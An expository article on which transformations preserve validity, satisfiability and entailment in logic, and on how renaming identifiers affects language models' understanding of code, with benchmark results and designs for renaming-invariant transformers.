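Capture is a danger here as well. If $p$ is a statement that does not depend on $x$, then $p\to\forall x\,p$ is valid. Replacing $p$ with $x\geq 0$ gives $x\geq 0\to\forall x\,(x\geq 0)$, which fails for $x=3$ because not every number is at least zero. *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) uses this example to explain why its substitution rule does not allow a replacement that puts a free variable where it would become bound. The logic describes systems that combine programs with continuous motion, and in it processes, like quantifiers, can bind variables. For example, the principle "if $p$ is true now, it will still be true after process $a$" fails if $p$ is "$x\geq 0$" and $a$ steadily lowers $x$.

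Uniform substitution preserves validity, but not truth in a single interpretation. For example, "it is raining" may be true today while its replacement, "it is snowing", is false. A program must therefore apply the substitution to the whole argument, not just to one premise. From $p$ and $p\to q$ we can infer $q$, and the inference remains valid if we replace $p$ with the same expression in both premises. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) gives a general theorem of this kind for inferences whose conclusion holds in every interpretation in which the premises hold. The theorem restricts which variables the substitution may introduce.

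Merging two constants has the same one-sided effect. $P(a)$ does not entail $P(b)$, since Alice may be tall and Bob short. If a renaming changes $b$ to $a$, the question becomes whether $P(a)$ entails $P(a)$, and the answer changes from no to yes.

| Transformation | Valid | Not valid | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Reason the kept labels survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename bound variables without capture | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Same truth value in every interpretation |
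| Rename uninterpreted symbols one to one | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Interpretations of the two formulas pair up |
| Flip the sign of a letter everywhere | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Interpretations pair up with the letter's value reversed |
| Rewrite as an equivalent formula, such as $\neg(p\wedge q)$ as $\neg p\vee\neg q$ | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Same truth value in every interpretation |
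| Substitute uniformly without capture | Kept | $p\vee q$ becomes $p\vee\neg p$ | $p\wedge q$ becomes $p\wedge\neg p$ | Kept | Every new case corresponds to an old one |
| Merge two constants | Kept | $P(a)\to P(b)$ becomes $P(a)\to P(a)$ | $P(a)\wedge\neg P(b)$ becomes $P(a)\wedge\neg P(a)$ | Kept | Every new case corresponds to an old one |
| Weaken $A$ to $A\vee B$ | Kept | $p$ becomes $p\vee\neg p$ | Kept | $p\wedge\neg p$ becomes $(p\wedge\neg p)\vee q$ | New formula is true wherever the old one was |
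| Strengthen $A$ to $A\wedge B$ | $p\vee\neg p$ becomes $(p\vee\neg p)\wedge q$ | Kept | $p$ becomes $p\wedge\neg p$ | Kept | New formula is false wherever the old one was |
| Strengthen $A$ to $A\wedge r$, where $r$ is a new letter | $p\vee\neg p$ becomes $(p\vee\neg p)\wedge r$ | Kept | Kept | Kept | As in the row above, and $r$ can always be true |

*Effects of common transformations on four labels. A cell with formulas gives an example in which the label changes.*

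The table also covers entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the formula "if the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. Adding a premise weakens that formula, since the conclusion has to hold only when the extra premise is also true. It therefore can't destroy an entailment, but it can create one. For example, $p$ alone does not entail $q$, but $p$ and $q$ together do. So adding premises to correct arguments in a dataset preserves their label, but adding them to incorrect arguments may make those arguments correct.

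The last row shows that a substitution can change a formula's meaning and still preserve satisfiability. $A\wedge r$ is a stronger claim than $A$, but it is satisfiable exactly when $A$ is.

### An experiment with satisfiability

*Augment with Care* (Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2022) tested how much these distinctions matter when a network learns to predict satisfiability. Each formula consisted of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consisted of letters or negated letters joined by "or". Labelling such a formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable can take a very long time, but many transformations that preserve the label are quick to apply.

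Resolution is one such transformation. From the clauses $p\vee q$ and $\neg p\vee r$ we can infer $q\vee r$, because $r$ must be true if $p$ is true, and $q$ must be true if $p$ is false. Adding the inferred clause leaves the formula equivalent to the original. Variable elimination instead replaces the two original clauses with $q\vee r$. If $p$ occurs nowhere else, the result is satisfiable exactly when the original was, but it is not equivalent. The two original clauses have four satisfying assignments of $p$, $q$ and $r$, while $q\vee r$ has three of $q$ and $r$. Variable elimination would therefore produce wrong labels if the task were to count solutions.

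Duan and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled formulas with SimCLR's contrastive loss, so that two transformed versions of a formula received similar vectors. They then fitted a simple classifier to those vectors using 100 labelled formulas, with another 500 for tuning. For comparison, they repeated the process with general-purpose graph transformations, such as dropping clauses at random. These are not designed to preserve satisfiability and can easily pair a satisfiable formula with an unsatisfiable one. In the SR dataset, changing the sign of one letter in one clause is enough to make any satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

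| Dataset | Best label-preserving pair | Best general-purpose pair | Clauses added by resolution | Same number of random clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 95.1% | 54.4% | 86.4% | 55.6% |
| Power Random 3SAT | 93.3% | 59.1% | 92.6% | 52.8% |
| Double Power | 86.0% | 70.0% | 84.8% | 64.7% |
| Popularity Similarity | 96.9% | 65.5% | 96.9% | 68.9% |

*Accuracy in predicting satisfiability. About half the formulas in each dataset were satisfiable, so guessing would score about 50%.*

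The last two columns give the cleaner comparison because both methods add the same number of clauses, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. The network trained with label-preserving transformations also matched the best supervised baseline using a hundredth of the labels. The formulas had only 10 or 20 letters each. The result also concerns contrastive training, where a bad transformation creates a false pair rather than the false label it would create in ordinary augmentation.

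### Truth under a change of notation

The rows of the table on renaming and merging are instances of a principle that Goguen and Burstall's *Institutions* (1992) summarises as "Truth is invariant under change of notation." Computer scientists use many different logics to specify what programs should do, and Goguen and Burstall wanted results that would apply to all of them. They defined an institution as a logical system with four parts: vocabularies, sentences written in each vocabulary, models that interpret each vocabulary, and a relation that determines which sentences are true in which models.

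A translation $\tau$ maps one vocabulary to another. It carries sentences forwards, from the old vocabulary to the new one, and it carries models backwards. For example, let $\tau$ map the constants $a$ and $b$ to a single constant $c$. If $m$ is a model of the new vocabulary in which $c$ names Alice, then the corresponding model of the old vocabulary, $\tau(m)$, is one in which $a$ and $b$ both name Alice. The defining requirement of an institution is that, for every sentence $e$ in the old vocabulary,

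$$m\models\tau(e)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\tau(m)\models e,$$

where $\models$ means "makes true". In the example, the translated sentence $P(c)$ is true in the new model exactly when $P(a)$ is true in the old one. Goguen and Burstall show that first-order logic and several other systems meet this requirement.

Translation therefore preserves entailment. Suppose some premises entail $e$, and take any new model in which the translated premises are true. By the requirement, the original premises are true in the corresponding old model. Then $e$ is also true there, so the translation of $e$ is true in the new model.

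The converse can fail, as Goguen and Burstall point out. $P(a)$ does not entail $P(b)$ because in some models $a$ names someone tall and $b$ names someone short. When both names are replaced by $c$, no model of the new vocabulary corresponds to any of these, because $c$ can name only one person. The translated entailment therefore holds even though the original does not. Under a one-to-one renaming, every old model comes from some new one, so invalid arguments stay invalid.

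### Which symbols have to stay fixed

All of this assumes a division between symbols with a fixed meaning, such as "and" and "every", and symbols open to interpretation, such as $P$ and $a$. In *What are Logical Notions?*, a lecture first given in 1966, Tarski (1986) proposed using symmetry to make this division. Goguen and Burstall change the words and ask what remains true, whereas Tarski rearranges the objects that the words describe.

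He took the idea from the nineteenth-century mathematician Felix Klein, who classified geometries by their transformations. The more transformations a geometry allows, the fewer notions are preserved by all of them. Euclidean geometry allows figures to be enlarged or shrunk uniformly, which preserves the difference between a right-angled triangle and an equilateral one but not the difference between a metre and a yard. Affine geometry also allows uneven stretching, which can turn any triangle into any other but not into a quadrangle. Topology allows any continuous bending, which can turn a triangle into a circle.

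Tarski proposed calling a notion logical if it is unchanged by every one-to-one rearrangement of all the objects in the world. No individual object is logical, since some rearrangement swaps it with another. The only logical classes of objects are the class of everything and the empty class, because any other class has a member that can be swapped with a non-member.

Exactly four relations between two objects are logical. A rearrangement can turn any pair of different objects into any other such pair, and any object paired with itself into any other object paired with itself, but it can't turn one sort of pair into the other, so there are two orbits. A logical relation has to include all or none of each orbit, which gives $2\times2=4$ possibilities: the relation that always holds, the one that never holds, identity, and difference.

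Swapping 3 and 5 turns the true statement $5>3$ into the false statement $3>5$, so "greater than" is not preserved under every permutation of the numbers. A program can treat $>$ as an arbitrary relation when the label is "valid", because validity covers every possible meaning of the symbol, but not when the label is "true of the natural numbers".

Philosophers disagree about whether Tarski's criterion is right. Denis Bonnay argues that it counts too many operations as logical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logical Constants* describes a connective that behaves like "or" in domains of some sizes and like "and" in others. This connective passes even a revised version of the test, which Solomon Feferman considered a strong reason to adopt a stricter test. Tarski showed that whether set membership counts as logical depends on how one sets up set theory. The dispute matters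 little for augmentation in practice, because the definition of a formal language specifies which of its symbols are fixed.

### Conditions a program has to check

Even a sound kind of transformation can go wrong in the details. A program that transforms logic or mathematics problems has to check several things:

- Names should not collide. Renaming $a$ to $b$ in a formula that already contains $b$ merges the two. A swap also has to happen all at once. Replacing $a$ with $b$ and then $b$ with $a$ turns $R(a,b)$ into $R(b,b)$ and then into $R(a,a)$.
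- Types and arities have to match, where an arity is the number of arguments a symbol takes. "Is tall" takes one and "is a parent of" takes two, so exchanging them produces strings that are not formulas at all. In a language with types, the name of a person can't replace the name of a number.
- Interpreted symbols should stay as they are. Over the natural numbers, replacing $>$ with $<$ turns $\forall x\,\exists y\,(y>x)$ into a false statement, because no natural number is less than 0.
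- Any background theory needs the same transformation. Suppose the background contains "every cat is an animal" and the problem contains "Tom is a cat". If the program changes "cat" to "dog" only in the problem, "Tom is an animal" no longer follows. Goguen and Burstall prove that it is enough to check that each translated axiom follows from the new background theory. The program does not have to check all the old theory's consequences.
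- Hypotheses that depend on each other have to stay in order. In basic first-order logic the premises form a set, so their order is irrelevant. In many languages for computer-checked mathematics, however, "let $n$ be a natural number" has to come before "let $m$ be a number less than $n$". The order of quantifiers matters too. $\exists y\,\forall x\,(y>x)$ means that one number is greater than every number, which is false.
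- Algebraic laws have to hold for the objects in question. $(a-b)+b=a$ is true of the integers. But many proof systems define subtraction on the natural numbers so that it never goes below zero. There $2-3=0$, and $(2-3)+3$ is 3 instead of 2.
- Equal things are not interchangeable in every context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry and Donald are the same person. "Dick knows that Harry is wicked" still does not imply "Dick knows that Donald is wicked", because Dick may not know that they are the same. Standard first-order logic excludes such contexts, but problems written in English often contain them.

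### Proofs and fresh names

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* reports that logicians who work on proofs have long criticised institutions for favouring models. This matters for augmentation because a transformation can preserve the truth of a theorem and still invalidate its proof.

Suppose the premises are $\forall x\,(P(x)\to Q(x))$ and $\forall x\,P(x)$, and the goal is $\forall x\,Q(x)$. A proof can pick a constant $c$ to stand for an arbitrary object and proceed as follows:

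1. $P(c)$, from the second premise.
2. $P(c)\to Q(c)$, from the first premise.
3. $Q(c)$, from steps 1 and 2.
4. $\forall x\,Q(x)$, because $c$ could have been anything.

Step 4 is correct only if $c$ is fresh, meaning that it does not occur in the premises. Otherwise, we could start from the premise that Alice is tall and conclude that everyone is.

If we add the premise $R(c)$, the conclusion still follows, because adding a premise never destroys an entailment. But the proof is no longer correct as written, because $c$ is no longer fresh. Renaming $c$ within the proof to a constant that occurs nowhere in the premises fixes this. To prove that premises can always be added, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead renames $c$ in the enlarged set of premises. It then shows that the conclusion also follows from the enlarged set as it was before the renaming, because the conclusion contains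 neither the old name nor the new one.

A similar condition applies when a proof introduces a name for an object known to exist. Suppose someone is in Paris and someone is in Rome. We may call the first person $c$ and the second $d$. If we call both $c$, we can conclude that someone is in both cities at once, which does not follow. Merging constants in the statement of a theorem keeps it valid, as the table shows, but merging constants introduced for different objects in a proof can make the proof incorrect.

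The safe transformation for a dataset of theorems with proofs is to apply the same one-to-one renaming to each statement and its proof. Replacing a statement with an equivalent one takes more work. For example, a proof of $\neg p\vee\neg q$ is not a proof of $\neg(p\wedge q)$, so the program has to add the steps that lead from one to the other or find a new proof.

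## Renaming identifiers in programs

Most of the names in a program are there for human readers. If a programmer changes `total` to `v` throughout a function, the computer usually carries out the same steps. Local variables resemble the bound variables of a formula, and renaming them is an easy way to make new training examples from existing code. But renaming can change behavior if the program looks up its own names while it runs or if other programs depend on them.

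### When a program behaves the same after renaming

This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def receipt(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return "Total: {}".format(total)
```

`receipt([2, 3])` returns the text "Total: 5", and it still does if `total` becomes `v` on both lines. The next function returns the same text:

```python
def receipt(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return "Total: {total}".format(**locals())
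```

Here `locals()` collects the function's variables by name, and `format` looks for one named `total`. An ordinary renaming tool doesn't change the word inside the quotation marks because it is part of a string. When the tool renames the variable to `v`, the lookup fails and the program stops with an error.

Some renamings break even the first function. Changing `total` to `sum` produces `sum = sum(prices)`. Python then treats `sum` as a local variable throughout the function, so the call on the right-hand side fails because `sum` has no value yet. This is called shadowing, where a local name hides another meaning of the same name, and it is closely related to variable capture. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, avoid shadowing by choosing names that match no existing symbol or Python built-in.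 They also apply the same replacements throughout each scope, the region of a program in which a name refers to one variable.

Renaming the parameter `prices` can break a program, because a caller may write `receipt(prices=[2, 3])`. The Python proposal for positional-only parameters explains that once callers use the name of a library function's parameter, changing it breaks their code. Callers also depend on the names of a library's functions and classes.

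Names can also matter outside the code. If a program saves customer records with a field named `email`, a new version that looks for `f1` will not find that field in the old files. The testing tool pytest normally finds tests by looking for functions whose names begin with `test`. If `test_refund` becomes `f2`, pytest skips it, and the remaining tests may all pass.

A program can assemble a name while it runs, for example by joining "to" and "tal" into "total". Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, point out that finding every such case is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all programs. To work around this, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, rename only names defined inside the code they show the model, exclude cases where the program might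 look up a name, and check that nothing else in the syntax has changed. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska instead run each altered program against its tests, which can catch errors only in the behaviour they cover.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoid the problem by leaving the program unchanged. Their software shows a coding agent new names, then changes the names in its commands back to the old ones before running them.

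### Which tasks keep their labels

Even a renaming that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged can change the correct answer to a question about the program.

| Task | Correct answer after a safe renaming |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a test passes | Same |
| Predict what a function returns | Same |
| Complete or repair a function | Same code with the new names |
| Decide whether a tool has disguised a variable's name | Can change from no to yes |
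| Suggest the variable's original name | Same, but no longer visible in the code |
| Report the variable's current name | The new name |

Completion is an equivariant task, so when Shen and colleagues rename identifiers in the beginning of a function, they make the same changes in the hidden remainder and in the function name that the tests use.

Some training sets use the original name as the label. *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025) replaces one variable in a C++ function with a placeholder and trains a model to recover its name, such as `jsonValue`. Renaming that variable to `v` before building the example would make the label `v`, which is useless as a suggestion. Renaming the other variables would preserve the label but remove clues to it. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) studies a related task on 175,864 methods whose names had been processed by obfuscators, tools that make code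 hard to read. Models recovered suitable names best when given the surrounding class and the methods directly connected by calls.

### Names as evidence of intent

A serious objection to training a model to ignore names is that they are often the best evidence of what a program's author wanted it to do. Suppose a function named `largest` returns the smallest number in a list. The name is irrelevant to predicting the output, but it is the main reason to suspect a bug. Renaming the function to `f` removes that reason without changing what the program does.

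Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, show how much a model's summary of code can depend on the names in it. They gave GPT-4o a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper, and it identified the game. After they replaced the names, it described line by line how the code updated a grid and never mentioned Minesweeper. On ClassEval, a benchmark of such classes, renaming lowered the score of GPT-4o's summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, as judged by another copy of GPT-4o. On solutions to programming contests, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Names in the contest programs have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming removed less information.

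A lower score after renaming therefore does not always mean that the model failed to reason. Shen and colleagues make the same point, noting that descriptive names also help human programmers find certain defects faster. They asked three models for the types of 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code, so the names were unnecessary. Replacing a variable's name with a placeholder, or with a name that suggested the wrong type, made no statistically significant difference.

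False names have a different effect. Another experiment by the same researchers gave models a piece of code and had them choose between a description of it and a description of an unrelated program.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the unrelated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
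| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

*Accuracy in choosing the correct description. Guessing would score 50%.*

Replacing names with placeholders barely hurt the performance of three of the four models, but false names still misled them in about a quarter of cases. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Ordinary code can also contain false names. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found that random names could improve precision in recognising algorithms, possibly because a method originally named "sort" was no longer mistaken for a bubble sort when it was something else.

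The choice of replacement names also affects training. Placeholders such as `var1` are easy to recognise, so a model trained on a mixture of original and renamed programs could learn to use names when they are informative and rely on the code when they are not. Names borrowed from other programs are not easily recognised as replacements, so training heavily on them would make all names less reliable as evidence.

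### Swapped functions in Python

In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a change in what names mean. Python lets a programmer swap two built-in functions with a line such as `len, print = print, len`. Afterward, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays things on the screen. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and put a swap before each. They then compared the probability a model assigned to the original body, which was now wrong, with the probability it assigned to the correct version, in which the two names were exchanged.

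Every model scored this way always preferred the wrong version. In Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 families, larger models generally preferred it more strongly, although each family had only a few sizes. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend with size. Chat models, which had to pick the correct program from a pair, also did much worse than guessing. Anthropic's models were right 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

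The test is harder than ordinary renaming because it gives familiar names the opposite of their usual roles. Real programs almost never do this, so a model that has learned what code usually looks like will assign the correct version a low probability. The results also describe models that are several generations old.

### Predicting what renamed programs return

Predicting a program's output is a cleaner test, because renaming does not remove any information that the answer requires. Le and colleagues selected 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. They replaced the names in four ways and ran each program five times. These are the results for the contest programs:

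| Model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalike strings | Medical terms and the like | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

*Average share of outputs predicted correctly on a single attempt.*

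Every renaming lowered every score here. Lookalike strings, which consist of easily confused characters, lowered scores more than misleading names did, which suggests that the models were not mainly relying on what the names meant. Some of the loss may come from the difficulty of telling variables apart, which would trouble a human reader too. The results on ClassEval were more mixed, and the sample is small, so GPT-4o's fall from 76.6% to 70.2% with placeholders amounts to two or three programs.

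Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names also help models recall memorised answers. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the old input. On the contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with lookalike strings and three times with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never did it on those programs. Memorisation plausibly explains part of the effect of renaming, but the counts are too small to show how much.

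Orvalho and Kwiatkowska got a different result in a larger experiment, which tested nine models on 479 LiveCodeBench programs and 800 short functions from another benchmark, CRUXEval. Renaming variables raised the scores of eight of the nine models on both benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 62.6% to 76.6% and GPT-5.2's from 97.1% to 98.5%, while Gemini 3's fell from 100% to 68.1%. The experiment also tested reversing comparisons, swapping the branches of if-else statements, turning one kind of loop into another, and writing out a loop's last steps separately. The last of these changes produced the paper's best-known figure, a drop of up to 70%.

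The scoring probably explains some of this. Each program could have two renamed variants, and the scores count distinct programs with a correct prediction, so renaming may have given models a second chance. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop in scores from changing loops, because some programs have no suitable loop. If those programs count as failures, no model can reach 100%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 29.0% and 29.6% after the loop change, as expected if only about 30% of the programs could be changed. The renaming results still show that individual predictions are unstable. On 23.6% of the LiveCodeBench programs, SemCoder, a model trained to reason about code, failed on the original but succeeded after renaming.

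Renaming variables may change a model's internal state less than its answers. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five models to recognise a variable's role, such as adding up values or keeping the best one so far. After neutral renaming, the classifiers ranked a variable with the role above one without it about 88% of the time, a drop of only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. A classifier that saw only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49%, or chance. The models' activations therefore contain information about a variable's role that does not depend on its name, though the models may not always use it.

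### Familiar names in real repositories

Coding agents work on whole repositories, where they also use names to find the right file. Chen, Yang and their co-authors tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from popular public projects. They replaced names consistently, so if Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, every other name containing "Query" would change to match.

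Renaming lowered the share of issues solved from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. It also increased the average number of actions the agents took by 33% to 112%. In one Django issue, where the researchers also reworded the problem and rearranged the code, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

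The new names could themselves make the work harder, since "ledger" is a poor description of a database query. To check, the researchers applied the full set of changes to 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of these issues both with and without the changes, though it took 8% more actions with the changes. The equal solve rates support the view that part of its score on the older issues came from familiarity with the projects. But 17.27% is only 19 issues, and the check covered one model.

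### Fine-tuning on perturbed data

Ordinary fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task, does not reliably remove sensitivity to names. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) tests five models fine-tuned to repair bugs. Renaming local variables reduced the share of bugs they could fix within ten attempts by 50.5–57.3%, the largest drop among eight transformations. Adding information about the code's structure can help. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), random names lowered the quality of a fine-tuned model's summaries by 15.2%, but by only 0.3% for a version that also received a graph of the code.

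Researchers have also trained models on altered code. *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (2025) describes CodeFort, a 2024 method that combines many kinds of changes with a reward for consistent outputs. Shen and colleagues tried prompting and fine-tuning remedies but report that models remained sensitive to names.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, made a large comparison of ordinary and perturbed training data, but they changed the English descriptions of programming tasks, not the names in the code. They fine-tuned five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, on about 30,000 examples. The models then wrote short Python functions from original and perturbed descriptions. Relative degradation is the share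 of a model's original accuracy that it loses on the perturbed ones:

$$\text{relative degradation}=\frac{\text{accuracy on originals}-\text{accuracy on perturbed versions}}{\text{accuracy on originals}}.$$

| Training | Original descriptions | Perturbed descriptions | Mean relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
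| Fine-tuning on perturbed data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of perturbation, because they start from the same models and examples. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 65.4 of the 70 points of improvement. Perturbed data reduced degradation by another 4.6 points but lowered accuracy on the original descriptions by one point.

Even those 4.6 points overstate the benefit, because a model's relative degradation also falls if it does worse on the originals. Accuracy on perturbed descriptions rose by only half a point. Judging by the averages in the table, the reduction came more from the lower score on the originals than from the higher score on the perturbed versions. The effect also varied between models, with one version of CodeLlama improving from 25.4% to 29.3% on perturbed descriptions and DeepSeek-Coder falling from 45.2% to 42.4%.

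Some of the perturbations also do not reliably preserve meaning. Typing errors, changes of case or tense, and well-chosen synonyms usually leave a description understandable, but rephrasing is riskier. For example, one original task is to check whether a list contains two numbers closer together than some threshold. The rephrased version is to check that any two numbers in the list are that close, which most naturally means every pair. The tests stayed the same, so a model that followed the new wording literally would fail them. However, the examples in the description still showed the original meaning, so a model could infer it from them.

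Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes to function and variable names, so their results can't settle whether augmentation alone can eliminate sensitivity to names. Işık and Li (2026) argue in *Names Don't Matter* that it cannot, because a standard language model learns a separate representation for each token, so two interchangeable names start out as different inputs. They propose changing the architecture instead.

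## Variable renaming in transformers trained on logic

A transformer represents each symbol with a separate vector, called an embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. A network that has learned to handle $a\vee b$ may therefore still handle $c\vee d$ badly. If $f$ never occurs in the training data, the network never learns how to use the vector for $f$, and it may not have one at all.

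Hiding the variable names altogether would make $a\vee\neg b$ indistinguishable from $a\vee\neg a$, though only the second is valid. The network's output must depend on which occurrences match, but not on what the matching symbols are called. With augmentation, the network learns this from examples, while other methods build it into the input or the network itself.

### Graphs without variable names

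Some of the first solutions came from automated theorem proving. In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained a network called FormulaNet to judge which known statements would help prove a conjecture. Their program parses each formula into a tree and links every quantifier to the variables it binds. It then merges all occurrences of a variable into one node and replaces the variable's name with "VAR". The network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. FormulaNet was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 83% for the best earlier networks, which read formulas as text.

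To find out what the graph contributed, the researchers gave a simpler version of the network four kinds of input:

| Input | Original variable names | Names shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with variable names | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Tree with every variable called VAR | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Graph with variable names | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Graph without variable names | 89.9% | 89.9% |

*Accuracy on held-out conjectures. Guessing would score 50%.*

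The network in the second row is perfectly invariant to renaming but does poorly on the original formulas. Calling every variable VAR turns both $\forall x\,\exists y\,(y>x)$ and $\forall x\,\exists x\,(x>x)$ into the same tree, although the first is true of the natural numbers and the second is false. The graph distinguishes them, as de Bruijn indices do. In the first row, shuffling the names lowered accuracy below that of the tree without names. The network had apparently learned which letters mathematicians tend to use for what purposes, as well as which occurrences of a variable matched.

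FormulaNet still used the names of constants and functions. A version that ignored the graph's links scored 81.5%, so these names carry a lot of information. But theorem provers also create new symbols as they work, which have no established meaning. These made up almost 40% of symbol occurrences in the data for *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019). The paper's network removes the names of functions and predicates too, and represents each symbol only by its links to the terms that contain it. Negating a predicate everywhere changes the sign of its vector and leaves all the other vectors the same.

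When this network guided a theorem prover called leanCoP, the prover solved 1,322 test problems after one round of training. It solved 908 with an earlier learned guide and 510 with random choices. The earlier guide used hand-designed features and a different kind of model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance. In another test, the network predicted the original names of symbols from the structure of the formulas with 65% accuracy. Its mistakes included confusing union with intersection, which obey very similar laws.

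The encoding loses some information. For example, the network cannot distinguish $f(s,t,s)$ from $f(t,s,t)$. This is a milder form of the VAR problem, and Olšák and colleagues considered it acceptable.

These networks score formulas or choose among given steps rather than writing answers symbol by symbol, as a language model does. At a 2023 workshop, Ankner, Renda and Carbin presented *Renamer*, a code transformer that is invariant to variable renaming. On a task that involved simulating a computer processor, its error was 24.79% to 52.8% lower than a standard transformer's. Işık and Li point out that it was not designed to accept additional names after training.

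### Three methods for interchangeable symbols

Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2025), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, studied two tasks in which a transformer reads a formula and writes a solution. In the first, it finds truth values that satisfy a propositional formula. For example, the answer `a1b0` makes $a$ true and $b$ false. An answer can leave out symbols whose values don't matter.

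The second task uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time such as $X$ (at the next step) and $U$ (until). The formula $Xb\wedge(a\,U\,c)$ requires $b$ to be true at the second step, $c$ at some step, and $a$ at every step before that one. The transformer has to write a trace, which lists what holds at each step and ends in a loop that repeats forever. Both tasks are equivariant under renaming. Software can check every answer, even one that differs from the dataset's.

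The simplest method is random alpha-renaming, a form of augmentation. At each training step, the program draws a one-to-one renaming and applies it to both the formula and its answer. The table can contain more names than any one training formula uses. If it has ten names, a formula with three symbols might appear with $a$, $b$ and $c$ at one step and with $j$, $d$ and $g$ at another. This trains all ten vectors, but the network still learns each one separately.

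Işık and colleagues propose embeddings that are partly random. The vector for an interchangeable symbol has two parts:

$$\text{embedding of symbol } i=(\alpha,\ \beta_i).$$

The first part, $\alpha$, is learned and is the same for all interchangeable symbols, so it marks them as symbols of one kind. The second part, $\beta_i$, is random and distinguishes them from each other. The program draws new random parts at every training step, so the network can't come to depend on particular values. Operators such as $\wedge$ have their own learned vectors, with zeros in place of the random part. To add a symbol after training, the program draws another $\beta_i$.

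The program also scales the two parts to equal length so that neither outweighs the other. Without this step, accuracy on a test with up to ten symbols fell from 90.76% to 29.53% in temporal logic and from 77.70% to 14.12% in propositional logic. Training took 13% longer than with ordinary embeddings and about as long as with random renaming. But the method does not guarantee invariance, because the network can give different answers for different random draws.

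The Symbol-Invariant Transformer of Işık and Li does guarantee it. The network makes one copy of the formula, which they call a stream, for each symbol. In the stream for $a$, one embedding stands for $a$ and another stands for every other interchangeable symbol. The formula $(a\vee b)\wedge\neg c$ becomes:

| Stream | Formula |
|---|---|
| $a$ | (this ∨ other) ∧ ¬other |
| $b$ | (other ∨ this) ∧ ¬other |
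| $c$ | (other ∨ other) ∧ ¬this |

The network then works as follows:

1. It processes every stream separately with the same weights.
2. It merges the streams by averaging them at each position. Where a symbol occurs, it uses that symbol's own stream instead of the average.
3. Each stream draws on the merged version through attention. Steps 1 to 3 repeat in each layer.
4. To choose the next symbol of the answer, the network averages the streams' scores for operators and constants. It takes the score for $a$ from the stream for $a$, and so on.

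Renaming changes the order of the streams but not their contents. Since all streams share the same weights and an average does not depend on order, the model's answer to a renamed formula is always its original answer with the same renaming applied. This holds for any weights, as in other equivariant architectures.

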